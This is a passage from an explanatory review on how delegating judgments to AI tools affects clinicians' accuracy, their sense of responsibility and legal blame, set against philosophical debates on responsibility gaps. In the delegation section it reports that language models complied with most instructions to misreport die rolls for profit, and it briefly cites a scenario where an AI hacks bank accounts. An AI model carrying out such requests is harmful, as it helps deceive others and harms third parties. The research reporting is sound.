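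People don't seem to be more easily misled by machines than by other people. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, doctors received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert, and it reduced their accuracy by a similar amount. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* even reports that when the first opinion on a mammogram was wrong, the second reader had about twice the odds of reaching the right final decision if that opinion came from an AI rather than a person. A nurse who defers to an app might also have deferred to a confident colleague, so a fair comparison has to count the errors that come from deferring to either one.

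Doctors also ignore good advice. In Chanda and colleagues' study, participants failed to adopt the system's correct answer in more than a third of the cases where adopting it would have helped. In an earlier trial by Goh and colleagues, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and doctors without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Making staff more suspicious of every output would prevent some errors but cause others.

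A warning that varies with the case could work better than general suspicion. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors trained in AI diagnosed six cases with ChatGPT's advice, which again contained planted errors in three. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other. But the case ratings came from three other language models, so the doctors were also delegating part of the checking, which works only if those models don't make the same mistakes as ChatGPT.

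### Can people still judge without the tool?

A nurse can overrule a bad score only if she can still assess pain herself. The best-known evidence that regular AI use might erode such a skill comes from colonoscopy, where doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced software to point out suspicious growths. In colonoscopies performed without the software, the doctors found at least one adenoma 28.4% of the time in the three months before it was introduced and 22.4% of the time in the three months after.

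As Sánchez points out, this was a before-and-after comparison, not a randomised trial, so a change in patient mix or season could explain some of the drop.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it and after they stopped using it. They counted the procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

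| Doctors | Before | With the software | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with the software. Without it, their detection rate returned to roughly its earlier level, after adjustment for differences between patients. The experienced doctors' rate hardly changed. The trial could have missed a modest decline because some of the inexperienced doctors performed very few procedures in the last phase.

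Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies differ because of timing. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegians had stopped. The effect may therefore wear off, which would make it look more like a lapse of attention than a forgotten skill. But a care home that adopts a pain app normally keeps using it, so even a temporary decline would last for as long as staff had the app to rely on, which is also when they would need to check it. The colonoscopy studies can't establish whether nurses who use a pain app get worse at reading pain.

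### Choice and the feeling of responsibility

How well people judge and how responsible they feel can change independently. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, studied felt responsibility by asking 274 people to oversee a simulated delivery drone. In each of ten short videos, the drone ran into trouble, such as bad weather, and participants had seven seconds to pick a rescue action or reject them all. The screen always showed six actions. For some participants, a simulated AI greyed out the ones it classed as unsafe, leaving four, two or one to choose from. It always left the right action available, except in the last video, where every action led to a crash. Participants then rated how much they agreed with the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone."

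People who had only one action to choose felt less responsible than everyone else. Going from six actions to four or two made no detectable difference. Performance over the first nine videos followed the same pattern, with only the one-action group choosing more accurately than the others. People in that group also felt that they had done less to cause the crash and knew less about why it happened.

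The gain in accuracy is weak evidence about restricting people in general, because this AI was perfect until the last video. *Give Me a Choice* (2024), a companion paper, attributes the gain to the nature of the task and the highly accurate support. If a real tool left a nurse with only one option, she would make an error whenever she accepted a wrong one. The companion paper also found that people with a choice felt more autonomous and considered the task more meaningful, and that these effects grew over time.

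People with a single action could still refuse it, just as a nurse can formally refuse to go by a low score, but refusing couldn't save the drone. They rarely refused, and being able to do so did not make them feel as responsible as the people who had alternatives. Faas and colleagues call this a pseudo-choice and argue that it should not count as oversight.

No one could have prevented the crash in the last video, yet participants with more than one button to press felt more responsible for it. How responsible someone feels is therefore poor evidence of how responsible she is. An employer could exploit this by offering staff several useless options, which would make them feel accountable without giving them any influence. The experiment is also limited because the participants were laypeople online, a single statement was used to measure how responsible they themselves felt, and no real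 drone or person came to harm.

How responsible people feel also depends on what they have handed over. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (2026) reports that people who order a computer to act have no instinctive sense of having caused the result. Earlier research found the same for orders to other people. But in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), people who made moral choices after reading an AI's reasoning treated it as a guide and still felt that the decision was theirs. One said, "I felt that the authorship was mine." The interviews cannot show how much the AI influenced their choices. People who follow a tool but believe they made up their own minds have little reason to go back and check.

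### Telling doctors that they are responsible

If people take less care when they feel less responsible, one remedy is to tell them that they are responsible. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested this in a randomised experiment. They recruited 105 licensed doctors through a Chinese online platform and excluded nine who failed attention checks, leaving 96. Each doctor diagnosed five easy and five difficult written cases adapted from the Chinese medical licensing examination. For each case, doctors gave a diagnosis and a confidence rating, then saw ChatGPT's diagnosis and its reasons. If the two diagnoses differed, doctors could change their own before submitting a final answer.

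The four groups of 24 differed in what they read about responsibility. One group read nothing about it, one read that the doctor bore full responsibility, and one read that the doctor and the AI's developers shared it equally. The fourth group had "dynamic" responsibility, meaning that a reminder of it appeared when the doctor and ChatGPT disagreed.

| Message about responsibility | Final diagnoses correct | Calibration (lower is better) |
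|---|---|---|
| None | 0.592 | 0.150 |
| Doctor fully responsible | 0.596 | 0.193 |
| Equal sharing with developers | 0.496 | 0.383 |
| Reminder at disagreement | 0.717 | 0.040 |

Calibration is how closely people's confidence matches how often they are right. Liu and Wu measured it as the gap between the two on a scale from 0 to 1, so a doctor who is 80% confident but right 60% of the time has a gap of 0.2. Calibration matters because a well-calibrated doctor is more likely to know when she needs another test or a second opinion. An AI can disrupt it. In the autism study, clinicians tended to be more confident with the aid switched on, but their confidence did not track whether the aid was right.

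The gaps in the table are so small that each is probably the difference between a doctor's average confidence and her overall share of correct answers. If so, a doctor could have a gap of zero and still not know which of her diagnoses were wrong. The measure also doesn't show whether a doctor was too confident or not confident enough. But the equal-sharing group got half its diagnoses wrong and had a gap of 0.383, so its members were most likely far too confident.

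Telling doctors that they were fully responsible made no measurable difference to accuracy. The plausible effects range from a loss to a gain of almost one case in ten, so the experiment doesn't rule out a benefit. The doctors may have already assumed that they would take the blame, and the message didn't help them work out whether they or the AI was right when they disagreed.

Equal sharing lowered accuracy by about 10 percentage points, but this could be chance. Its effect on calibration was much clearer. The reminder shown at disagreement raised accuracy by 12.5 percentage points, with a plausible range from 4 to 21. This is a large effect for a few words on a screen, but each group had only 24 doctors, so the result needs repeating before a hospital relies on it.

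The reason for the improvement is also uncertain. Doctors in the full and equal groups also saw a prompt during each case, so the wording may have mattered as well as the timing. The equal group changed its diagnoses about as often but did worse, so the reminder did not simply make doctors more willing to change their minds. Perhaps it led them to examine the disagreement more closely, but Liu and Wu did not measure this.

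The doctors knew which message they had received, and they faced no real patients or lawsuits. Liu and Wu also warn that staff who see the same reminder every day may stop noticing it. In a care home the reminder might not appear at all, because a system can show it at the moment of disagreement only if it knows the user's own opinion, and the nurse in the hip case never recorded one before she read the score. If she had first been asked to write down whether she thought the resident was in pain, she would at least have had something to compare with the app's result.

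### Delegating an action

People can delegate actions as well as assessments, and delegating actions can tempt them to be dishonest. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), participants saw ten rolls of a die and earned more money for reporting higher numbers. When people reported the rolls themselves, about 95% were honest. Others had to let a machine report for them, and their honesty depended on how they instructed it.

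About 75% of people stayed honest when they had to write out which number the machine should report for each roll. About 50% did when they chose which set of examples the machine would learn from, where one set was honest and the others were not. About 15% chose full accuracy when they set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". Results were similar in a second study, where people could choose whether to delegate.

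Köbis and colleagues think that vague instructions make cheating feel less wrong, because people can get the machine to lie without telling it to. The results fit this explanation, but the researchers could not clearly interpret participants' answers about their moral emotions. The effect may also not depend on using a machine. When participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, they asked for no more cheating from a machine than from a person in the die game, and only slightly more in a game about paying tax. Machines and people differed more in how often they obeyed. Human agents carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, while the language models in the study, all from 2023 or 2024, carried out roughly 60% to 95%.

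The die-rollers saw the true number and delegated reporting it, which gave them a comfortable way to misreport it. A nurse who uses a pain app does not know how much pain the resident is in, and she delegates the assessment to find out. The danger in her case is that she stops looking for the facts. If she charts a wrong score in good faith, she has not lied, though she may have been careless.

An insurer that sets a claims tool to minimise payouts is closer to the die-rollers, because as well as asking for an assessment, it has chosen a goal that makes some answers more likely than others. A care home does the same when it sets a high cut-off for severe pain because it wants fewer calls to the doctor. The nurse who later reads the score may be honest, but that doesn't correct the cut-off.

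### Does feeling less responsible make people check less?

Randomised experiments support the claim that wrong advice makes people less accurate, and Faas and colleagues' experiment supports the claim that leaving people one option makes them feel less responsible. It is an inference that feeling less responsible makes a nurse check the tool less, so that its errors reach the patient. In the drone experiment, the people who felt least responsible were also the most accurate. Liu and Wu measured their doctors' accuracy but not how responsible they felt.

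Liu and Wu suggest that equal sharing led to poor results because of responsibility diffusion, the tendency to feel less responsible and take less care when others share the responsibility. They call this explanation plausible but not established. The equal-sharing group reported less mental effort than doctors who had read nothing about responsibility, which fits the idea that they left more of the work to the AI. But the group with the reminder also reported less effort and did best, which complicates the explanation.

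People can also follow wrong advice without feeling any less responsible. The doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study mostly gave way when the evidence for the wrong answer looked convincing, as anyone might when a well-read colleague advises them. A nurse could trust a low score because the app has usually been right, and still feel fully responsible for the resident. In that case, reminding her of her duty would do little, and giving her ten minutes to examine the hip would help more. To find out which explanation is right, researchers would have to vary what staff are told about responsibility, ask them how responsible they feel, and record whether they examine the patient before accepting the score.

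## Whom do jurors and other observers blame for a bad assisted decision?

Courts and other observers may hold a nurse more or less responsible for a resident's suffering than the nurse feels. Researchers have studied how observers assign blame mostly by asking members of the public to act as jurors in hypothetical malpractice cases. Many of these cases involve radiologists, because radiology has adopted AI faster than other areas of medicine.

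### When the AI found what the radiologist missed

In 2025, Michael Bernstein and colleagues published an experiment with 1,334 American adults in the journal NEJM AI. The radiology news site AuntMinnie gives the details in *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* In the experiment, 652 people read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed, and 682 read about one who had missed lung cancer. In both stories the radiologist faced a lawsuit, and participants decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. A "no" counted as siding with the patient. Each story had five versions, which differed in what they said about AI.

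| What participants read about the AI | Sided with patient: brain bleed | Sided with patient: lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it; 1% of its negative readings are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it; 50% of its positive readings are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Support for the radiologist was about 17 percentage points lower in the bleed case and 14 points lower in the cancer case when the AI's reading was correct than when there was no AI. When the AI made the same mistake as the radiologist, support was 6 and 2 points higher than without AI, but these differences could easily be due to chance.

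Telling participants the tool's error rates changed the result for the brain bleed. When they learned that its false discovery rate was 50%, the penalty for disagreeing with it disappeared. When the AI had also missed the bleed, learning that its false omission rate was 1% reduced support for the patient to 34%, well below the level without AI. In the cancer case, the same information moved opinion by only 6 or 7 points, which could be chance in groups of about 136 people. The researchers suggest that participants may have seen the two illnesses and their outcomes differently.

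In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, Bernstein says that people may fall into the trap of thinking that "AI is magic and gets everything perfect". Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *Docs' AI risk*, likewise write of a "baked-in assumption" that AI is never wrong. Jurors could also be harsher on this radiologist without believing that, because a flag is a warning to look again and suggests that the bleed was visible, so missing it afterwards looks more careless. A version in which a human colleague spotted the bleed would help to separate these explanations, but it wasn't among the five versions.

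Jurors also hear about a skewed sample of disagreements. When a radiologist overrules a false alarm, the patient is fine and nobody sues, so the overruled flags that juries hear about were nearly always right. Giving jurors the tool's error rate informs them of the false alarms that never reach court.

The figures can mislead jurors too. With a false discovery rate of 50%, a flagged patient still has an even chance of a brain bleed, but jurors may take the rate as an excuse for ignoring the flag. A low false omission rate is an average, and the nurse's resident, who was restless after a fall, was not an average case. A lawyer who defended the nurse by citing the app's overall rate would make her trust in the app look more reasonable than it was.

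### Reading the scan twice

The same team then tested whether radiologists could avoid the penalty by working in a different order. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* (Nature Health, March 2026), 282 participants read about a 50-year-old who came to an emergency department with signs of a stroke. The AI flagged the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient then received t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots but makes bleeding worse, and suffered irreversible brain damage. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, already knowing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it first without the AI and then with it, and reached the same wrong conclusion both times.

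After the single reading, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) after the double reading. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes participants as almost 50% more likely to side with the patient after a single reading, but the increase calculated from the counts is 41%. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) notes that the double-reading result is close to the earlier result without AI. Double reading therefore seems to remove the penalty for disagreeing with the AI, but it does not make jurors more lenient than they would have been without AI.

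The two versions differed in how often the radiologist read the scan and in whether the radiologist formed an opinion before seeing the AI's. Participants may have rewarded the extra effort, the independence or both. The difference matters because a second full reading takes up a radiologist's time, while a nurse can write down her own impression of a resident in seconds before she opens the app. In an interview for AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein says each practice has to weigh the time double reading takes against the legal risk.

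The radiologist in the story missed the bleed both times, so double reading reduced the blame without helping the patient. It could help real patients if it leads radiologists to examine disagreements more carefully, but a survey of mock jurors can't show whether it does. Recording a first opinion could also hurt the radiologist. If she saw the bleed at first and then changed her mind because the AI found nothing, the patient's lawyer could use the record to show when she abandoned the right answer. The experiment did not test this, because it included no case in which the AI missed the bleed.

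### Following advice about treatment

The idea that jurors might punish doctors for ignoring an AI predates today's chatbots. Legal scholars had worried instead that doctors would avoid useful AI advice because following it would expose them to lawsuits when it departed from standard care. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested this in March 2020 on about 2,000 American adults and analysed 1,356 of them after excluding those who failed comprehension checks.

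*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 repeat of an earlier experiment, with 1,202 American participants. Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor consulted an AI about her chemotherapy. The AI recommended either the standard dose or one five times as high, and the doctor either accepted the advice or gave the other dose. The treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision, so a higher rating means less blame.

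| Dose the doctor gave | Did the AI recommend it? | Rating, 2020 | Rating, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Yes | 5.77 | 5.45 |
| Standard | No | 4.55 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard | Yes | 5.09 | 5.16 |
| Nonstandard | No | 3.87 | 4.74 |

Whichever dose the doctor gave, having the AI's support raised the rating by 1.22 points in 2020 and by 0.42 points in 2023, about a third as much. Doctors gained no protection by rejecting unusual advice and keeping to the standard dose. Tobia and colleagues also note that participants judged doctors who accepted wrong advice from the AI more favourably than doctors who rejected correct advice.

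Courts that rely on experts might judge similarly. German courts usually appoint a medical expert, whose opinion often decides the case, so Tacconelli and colleagues also put the scenario to 248 doctors at four German academic hospitals. These doctors were more lenient overall than the American public, but when the AI advised the standard dose, they too rated a colleague who rejected the advice lower (5.31) than one who accepted it (6.03). The doctors may not be typical of court experts, who often have more specialised and forensic experience.

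### Dividing the blame between a person and an AI

The mock jurors judged only the doctor. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) instead asked people to divide responsibility between two members of a team. They recruited 1,801 participants online across four studies. Participants read about a pair who processed loans at a bank. Auditors blamed the pair for a mistake, but the story didn't indicate which of them had made it. Participants then rated one human member's share of the responsibility on a slider from 0 to 100. The other member was either an AI or a second human.

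| Mistake | Human being judged | Score when paired with an AI | Score when paired with a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory lending (first study) | Oneself | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| Falsified client finances | Someone else | 64.6 | 51.4 |
| Wrong file numbers | Someone else | 65.0 | 53.8 |
| Loans too large to repay | Oneself | 58.9 | 48.5 |
| Discriminatory lending (fourth study) | Someone else | 64.1 | 55.1 |
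| Discriminatory lending (fourth study) | Oneself | 55.6 | 45.3 |

In every comparison, participants assigned the human more responsibility when the teammate was an AI, by 7 to about 13 points. (The paper also gives a score of 65.6 for the falsified finances, which would make the largest shift 14 points, but 64.6 fits its other calculations better.) The shift was about as large for a clerical error that made colleagues work some overtime as for falsifying clients' finances. It also appeared when participants imagined themselves in the team, although people generally like to avoid blame. Participants still gave the AI between 35 and 52 of the 100 points.

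Nyilasy and colleagues think that people hold the human more responsible because they see the AI as less autonomous, meaning less free to choose what it does. In the second study, participants rated the autonomy of the two teammates, and these ratings statistically accounted for 5.3 points of an average shift of 12.2, leaving more than half of it unexplained. The researchers tested two other explanations, that working with an AI threatens people's self-worth and that people see less of a mind in an AI, but neither accounted for the rest. The evidence for autonomy is also only correlational. Participants rated autonomy after assigning responsibility, so some may have described the human as freer to justify having blamed them.

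The team did not preregister the studies, meaning it did not publicly commit to its hypotheses and analyses beforehand. This leaves more room to choose analyses that favour the expected result, though finding the same pattern in all four studies makes a fluke less likely. The evidence is weakest in the first study, which had the smallest shift.

The bigger problem with applying these results to the nurse is that an app is more like her adviser than her teammate, and the difference between humans and AI nearly disappears for advisers. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), observers judged people who had followed advice to act selfishly. They held those people mostly responsible whether the adviser was a human or an AI. On a scale where 50 meant the adviser and the person advised were equally responsible, they gave a human adviser 37.8 and an AI adviser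 35.7. They also did not punish people less for following a human than for following an AI.

Blame may depend more on what each party did than on whether it was human. In one set of scenarios in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), one party told another to make money, and the second chose to hack bank accounts. Participants put more blame on whichever party did the hacking, human or AI. In a hospital or care home, a human nearly always charts the score or withholds the painkiller, so this pattern would also lead people to blame staff.

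The slider in the bank studies left out the bank and the company that made the AI, and people may spread blame more widely when they can. *From Assistance to Autonomy* reviews earlier research and reports that the public mostly holds doctors responsible for harm in AI-assisted care, while doctors more often point to developers and institutions. It also reports that institutions get more blame when AI was involved in the harm. If the resident's family could divide the blame among the nurse, the doctor, the home, the app's maker and the regulator, they might give the nurse a smaller share than if they had to choose between her and the app.

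### Superhuman standards

In a 2025 article in JAMA Health Forum, Shefali Patil, Christopher Myers and Yemeng Lu-Myers argued that AI worsens an old problem for doctors. The public tends to "superhumanise" doctors, crediting them with extraordinary mental, physical and moral abilities and expecting too much of them. Hospitals now also expect doctors to use AI to reduce errors, and to know when it is wrong. But doctors do not choose the systems that hospitals buy, and makers seldom reveal how their algorithms work. In Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025), Myers relays one doctor's complaint that AI is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, "and I don't know when or why".

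In Texas McCombs' *Doctors Need Better Guidance on AI*, Patil says that a doctor who ignores the AI and makes a mistake has to explain why she didn't follow it, while one who follows a wrong recommendation takes the blame because the AI is not a person. Patil and her co-authors predict that this pressure will make doctors second-guess themselves, burn out and make more mistakes. They want hospitals to provide guidelines and simulation training, track when AI advice has helped or harmed patients, and report the results to doctors.

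The experiments support only part of this argument. Mock jurors punished radiologists for overruling an AI that was right, but did not punish them more when the AI had made the same mistake. Participants in the chemotherapy studies judged doctors who followed bad advice less harshly than those who rejected good advice. Following the AI therefore looks safer than overruling it, but doctors are at risk either way, since half of the mock jurors sided with the patient even when the AI had also missed the bleed. The prediction about burnout and errors is more speculative. Patil says it extrapolates from research on decision-making that is not specific to doctors.

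### From a questionnaire to a courtroom

The mock jurors read a short story and answered alone, while real jurors hear witnesses and deliberate. Deliberation could make the effect of AI larger. Suppose each of twelve jurors independently sided with the patient at the rate found in the brain-bleed experiment. A majority would initially favor the patient in 56% of juries if there was no AI, and in 92% if the AI had found the bleed. If every jury ended up agreeing with its initial majority, the 17-point gap in individual opinions would become a 36-point gap in verdicts.

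Deliberation could also correct a mistake, since one juror who knows about false alarms can tell the other eleven. Each side would normally call an expert too, which Tobia and colleagues acknowledge their study left out. If the defence's expert always explained the tool's error rates, the versions of the NEJM AI experiment that included those rates would be a better guide to a trial than the versions that did not.

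Most malpractice claims settle before reaching a jury. Jurors' opinions can still matter, since a hospital that expects to lose in court will offer more to avoid a trial. But settlements also depend on the size of the injury, the cost of going to court and how much each side fears publicity. Settlements are mostly private and trials can take years, so researchers use invented cases. Their results are reasonably good evidence of which way AI shifts lay opinion, but they can't show how much more a hospital would pay.

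### The incentive to practise defensively

Defensive medicine means ordering tests or treatments, or avoiding risky patients, mainly to reduce the chance of being sued. If radiologists believe that jurors will punish them for overruling an AI, their safest course may be to follow up every flag.

In an invented example, an AI flags 100 scans, and half of the flags are false. A radiologist who checks them carefully dismisses 40 of the 50 false flags, but also 2 of the 50 real ones. Ordering further tests for all 100 patients instead avoids the 2 missed diagnoses but adds 40 unnecessary follow-ups. This may well be worthwhile for brain bleeds, but it may not be for a harmless-looking spot that would need an invasive biopsy. Fear of a lawsuit pushes her towards testing in both cases, because a patient is much more likely to sue over a missed cancer than over an unnecessary test. Grayson Baird,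 one of Bernstein's co-authors, says in Penn State's account that this causes patients anxiety and discomfort and raises health costs for everyone else.

The tools' design could add to the problem. Doctors interviewed for *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* worried that AI systems tend to favour sensitivity over specificity, which produces more false alarms. Radiologists also have particular reason to fear missing a diagnosis. According to AuntMinnie's *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs*, which reports on nearly 400,000 American cases, 71.3% of malpractice claims in radiology involve a diagnostic error, compared with 27.6% in other specialties. The average payment in recent radiology cases was about $344,000.

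On the dementia ward, the same incentive could lead to too little care instead of too much. A nurse who gets a low pain score can record it and do nothing more, or call the doctor based on her own impression. If she calls and the resident has a bad reaction to the morphine, the record will show that she went against the app. If she doesn't call and the resident turns out to have a broken hip, she can at least say that the app missed it too. The NEJM AI results suggest that this defence would work best if she could cite a low false omission rate. But none of the experiments tested a nurse or a pain score, and jurors may be less forgiving if the resident was visibly restless.

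A doctor who is confident that the AI is wrong still has a legal reason to overrule it, because preventing harm to the patient usually prevents a lawsuit. Tobia and colleagues point out that the risk of a lawsuit depends on how likely the patient is to be harmed as well as on how jurors would judge the doctor afterwards. The incentive to follow the AI is strongest when the doctor is unsure.

Pressure to defer to AI may sometimes help patients. According to a JAMA essay of August 2026, as reported by Medical Economics, where AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone, it is also better than doctors and AI together. Discouraging overrides in those areas could save lives, but it would do harm where doctors can detect something the tool can't.

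None of these experiments showed doctors changing how they treat patients because they feared blame. Liu and Wu came closest when they told doctors that they bore full responsibility, but did not count the tests those doctors would have ordered. In a more direct experiment, researchers would give radiologists the same scans and AI, and tell a randomly chosen half that any disagreement with the AI would go on the patient's permanent record. The researchers could then compare how many follow-up tests each group ordered and how many diseases each missed. If the group warned about the record ordered more tests but found hardly any more disease, the extra tests would probably be defensive.

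Malpractice insurers could supply the rest of the evidence, because they know what hospitals pay in private settlements. They could compare payments for similar missed diagnoses where a radiologist overruled a correct AI, where the AI also missed the disease, and where there was no AI. If payments were no higher in the first group, doctors would have less to fear from overruling an AI than the mock juries suggest.

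## Can delegation leave no one responsible, or the wrong person?

The mock jurors always had someone to blame, because each story they read was about a particular person, but this doesn't show that the person deserved the blame. Some philosophers argue that when a learning system causes harm, sometimes nobody deserves blame. Others reply that somebody nearly always does, and worry more that people will blame the wrong person.

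### Matthias's argument

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias starts with ordinary machines. A user who runs a machine according to its manual accepts responsibility for the results, because she knows from the manual what the machine will do and can therefore control it. She is responsible if she burns down her house with a candle, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because no user can expect that. Some accidents are nobody's fault. For example, an engineer who steers a vehicle on Mars using radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive is not to blame if it falls into a hole during a sandstorm.

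Matthias's argument about learning machines has three steps:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose between alternatives in light of them.
2. Nobody has that kind of control over what certain learning machines do.
3. So nobody is responsible for the harm these machines cause.

He adds that society will not give up the machines, because simpler programs cannot do the same work. Society will therefore keep suffering harms for which it cannot justly hold anyone responsible.

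Most of the paper defends the claim about control. When programmers wrote software line by line, they could trace an error to the line that caused it. A neural network stores what it has learned in a large table of numbers that nobody can interpret, so people can find out what it will do only by testing it. Some systems also keep learning after they are sold. Matthias imagines a lift that adjusts to traffic by trial and error and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour. The manufacturer can say that the lift had changed its own settings since it left the factory. A system that learns by trial and error also has to make some errors, so this one is not a defect.

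The manufacturer could still know how often its lifts go wrong. Matthias dismisses such statistics because they cannot rule out a particular error, and this is the weakest step in his argument. People are often responsible for harms they could foresee only as a risk. A drunk driver does not know whether he will hit anyone, but if he does, he is to blame. A maker whose tests show that its app misses one in ten residents in serious pain cannot predict which residents the app will miss, but it knows enough to warn care homes. If the maker keeps quiet, it is partly to blame for the misses. Matthias accepts something close to this in a footnote, where he says a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without properly advertising their dangers.

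### When a person still decides

Matthias mainly had in mind machines that act on their own, but one of his examples is a tool that looks for lung cancer cells in biopsy images. He thinks a human expert could not check each result and take responsibility for it, because the tool was for places without a pathologist, and if every machine had an expert to check it, nobody would need the machine. Hospitals have since bought such tools for experts to use, so the arrangement he ruled out is now common.

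In this arrangement, the expert keeps most of the control. The app did not stop the nurse from examining the resident's hip, but she may have lacked knowledge. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) illustrates the problem with an invented radiologist who suspects that a tumour is malignant. An AI with a better record than his classifies it as benign with high confidence. He has disagreed with the AI before and been wrong, so he defers to it and does not recommend a biopsy. The tumour is malignant, and the patient dies. The radiologist was free to recommend the biopsy, but he could not tell that this was one of the AI's rare mistakes, and even its programmers could not have told him why it happened.

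*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the current concept of a responsibility gap defective and proposes splitting it into "epistemic responsibility gaps", for problems of knowledge, and "control misalignments", for problems of control.

But a decision-maker does not always need to know why a tool gave its reading. Doctors often prescribe drugs without knowing how they work, as the philosopher Alex London has pointed out. They need to know how far to trust the drug, or the tool, for the patient in front of them. The nurse could have learned from one sentence in her training that a low score should be trusted less for a restless man who has just fallen, and nobody would have had to look inside the app to write it. If she was never taught this, the fault lies with the home or the maker, not with the opacity of the software.

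The radiologist is a harder case, because he had no sign that the AI was less reliable for this patient. But even if he trusted its assessment, he still had to decide whether to do a biopsy. If the AI is right in nine out of ten such disagreements, there is still a one-in-ten chance of cancer, which is a good reason for a biopsy. He is blameless only if the remaining chance of cancer was so small that a careful doctor would also have skipped the biopsy.

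### Is there a gap at all?

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates responsibility gaps. Giubilini (2025) summarises two of Tigard's reasons in *It Is Not About AI, It’s About Humans*. The first is that people who use an opaque tool know it is opaque and should take this into account before they use it. The second is that human decisions are often opaque too. A doctor with an unconscious bias against some patients does not know why she doubts them, but others still hold her responsible for how she treats them.

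The comparison between software and a biased doctor is imperfect because the doctor can try to correct her bias when colleagues confront her with it, whereas the app cannot respond to criticism in this way. This is a reason not to hold the app responsible, but Tigard's claim is about the people who use it, and both the nurse and the care home can respond to criticism.

Giubilini thinks the dispute depends on what doctors owed their patients before AI. If they owe reasonable care and an explanation when something goes wrong, a doctor who relied on a tool can meet both duties. She can explain that the tool is better than she is at this diagnosis, and that using it was in the patient's interest. Anyone who still sees a gap in responsibility must say what else she owed the patient, such as a guaranteed minimum of accuracy. A care home might owe something more. If it has promised families that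 a nurse will examine every resident after a fall, it breaks that promise by using an app instead, even an accurate one.

Another way to deny the gap is to trace responsibility back to whoever chose to delegate. In an example from the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci, a hospital has software allocate scarce supplies by lottery, and the staff are as responsible for the result as if they had thrown darts at a board. Lang and colleagues agree, but say the radiologist's case is different. The hospital had already decided to allocate by chance and left only the drawing of lots to the software, while the radiologist used the AI to find out what he should do. They also find it strange that a person should bear all of the blame when working with an AI but only some of it when working with another person.

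That last argument depends on whether an AI is more like a colleague or a textbook. If a doctor follows a misprint in a textbook, nobody thinks that part of the blame is missing because a book cannot bear it. People ask whether the doctor should have noticed and whether the publisher was careless, and if neither was at fault, they call it an accident. An AI that gives an answer about a particular patient influences a doctor more than a textbook does, but that influence is better evidence that the doctor has an excuse than that part of the blame is missing.

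Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, asks when such gaps would occur, without denying that they exist. He defines a gap as a case where nobody is responsible for what a system did because the system is autonomous. Autonomy never excuses carelessness, so an engineer who releases a self-driving vehicle without trying to anticipate the risks is to blame if it injures someone, however unpredictable it was. A gap can therefore occur only where everyone took proper care. But people who took proper care are usually not to blame for accidents with ordinary machines either. Those who believe in gaps need to describe conduct that would be blameworthy with an ordinary machine but blameless with an autonomous one, and Königs thinks they have yet to do so.

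The hip case supports him. The nurse saw that the resident was restless but moved on, and the home may have failed to train her, so someone is probably to blame. If the resident had been calm, the nurse had examined him and found nothing, and the maker had tested the app well, nobody would be to blame. The same would be true if an X-ray had missed a hairline crack, so it makes no difference that the app learned from data.

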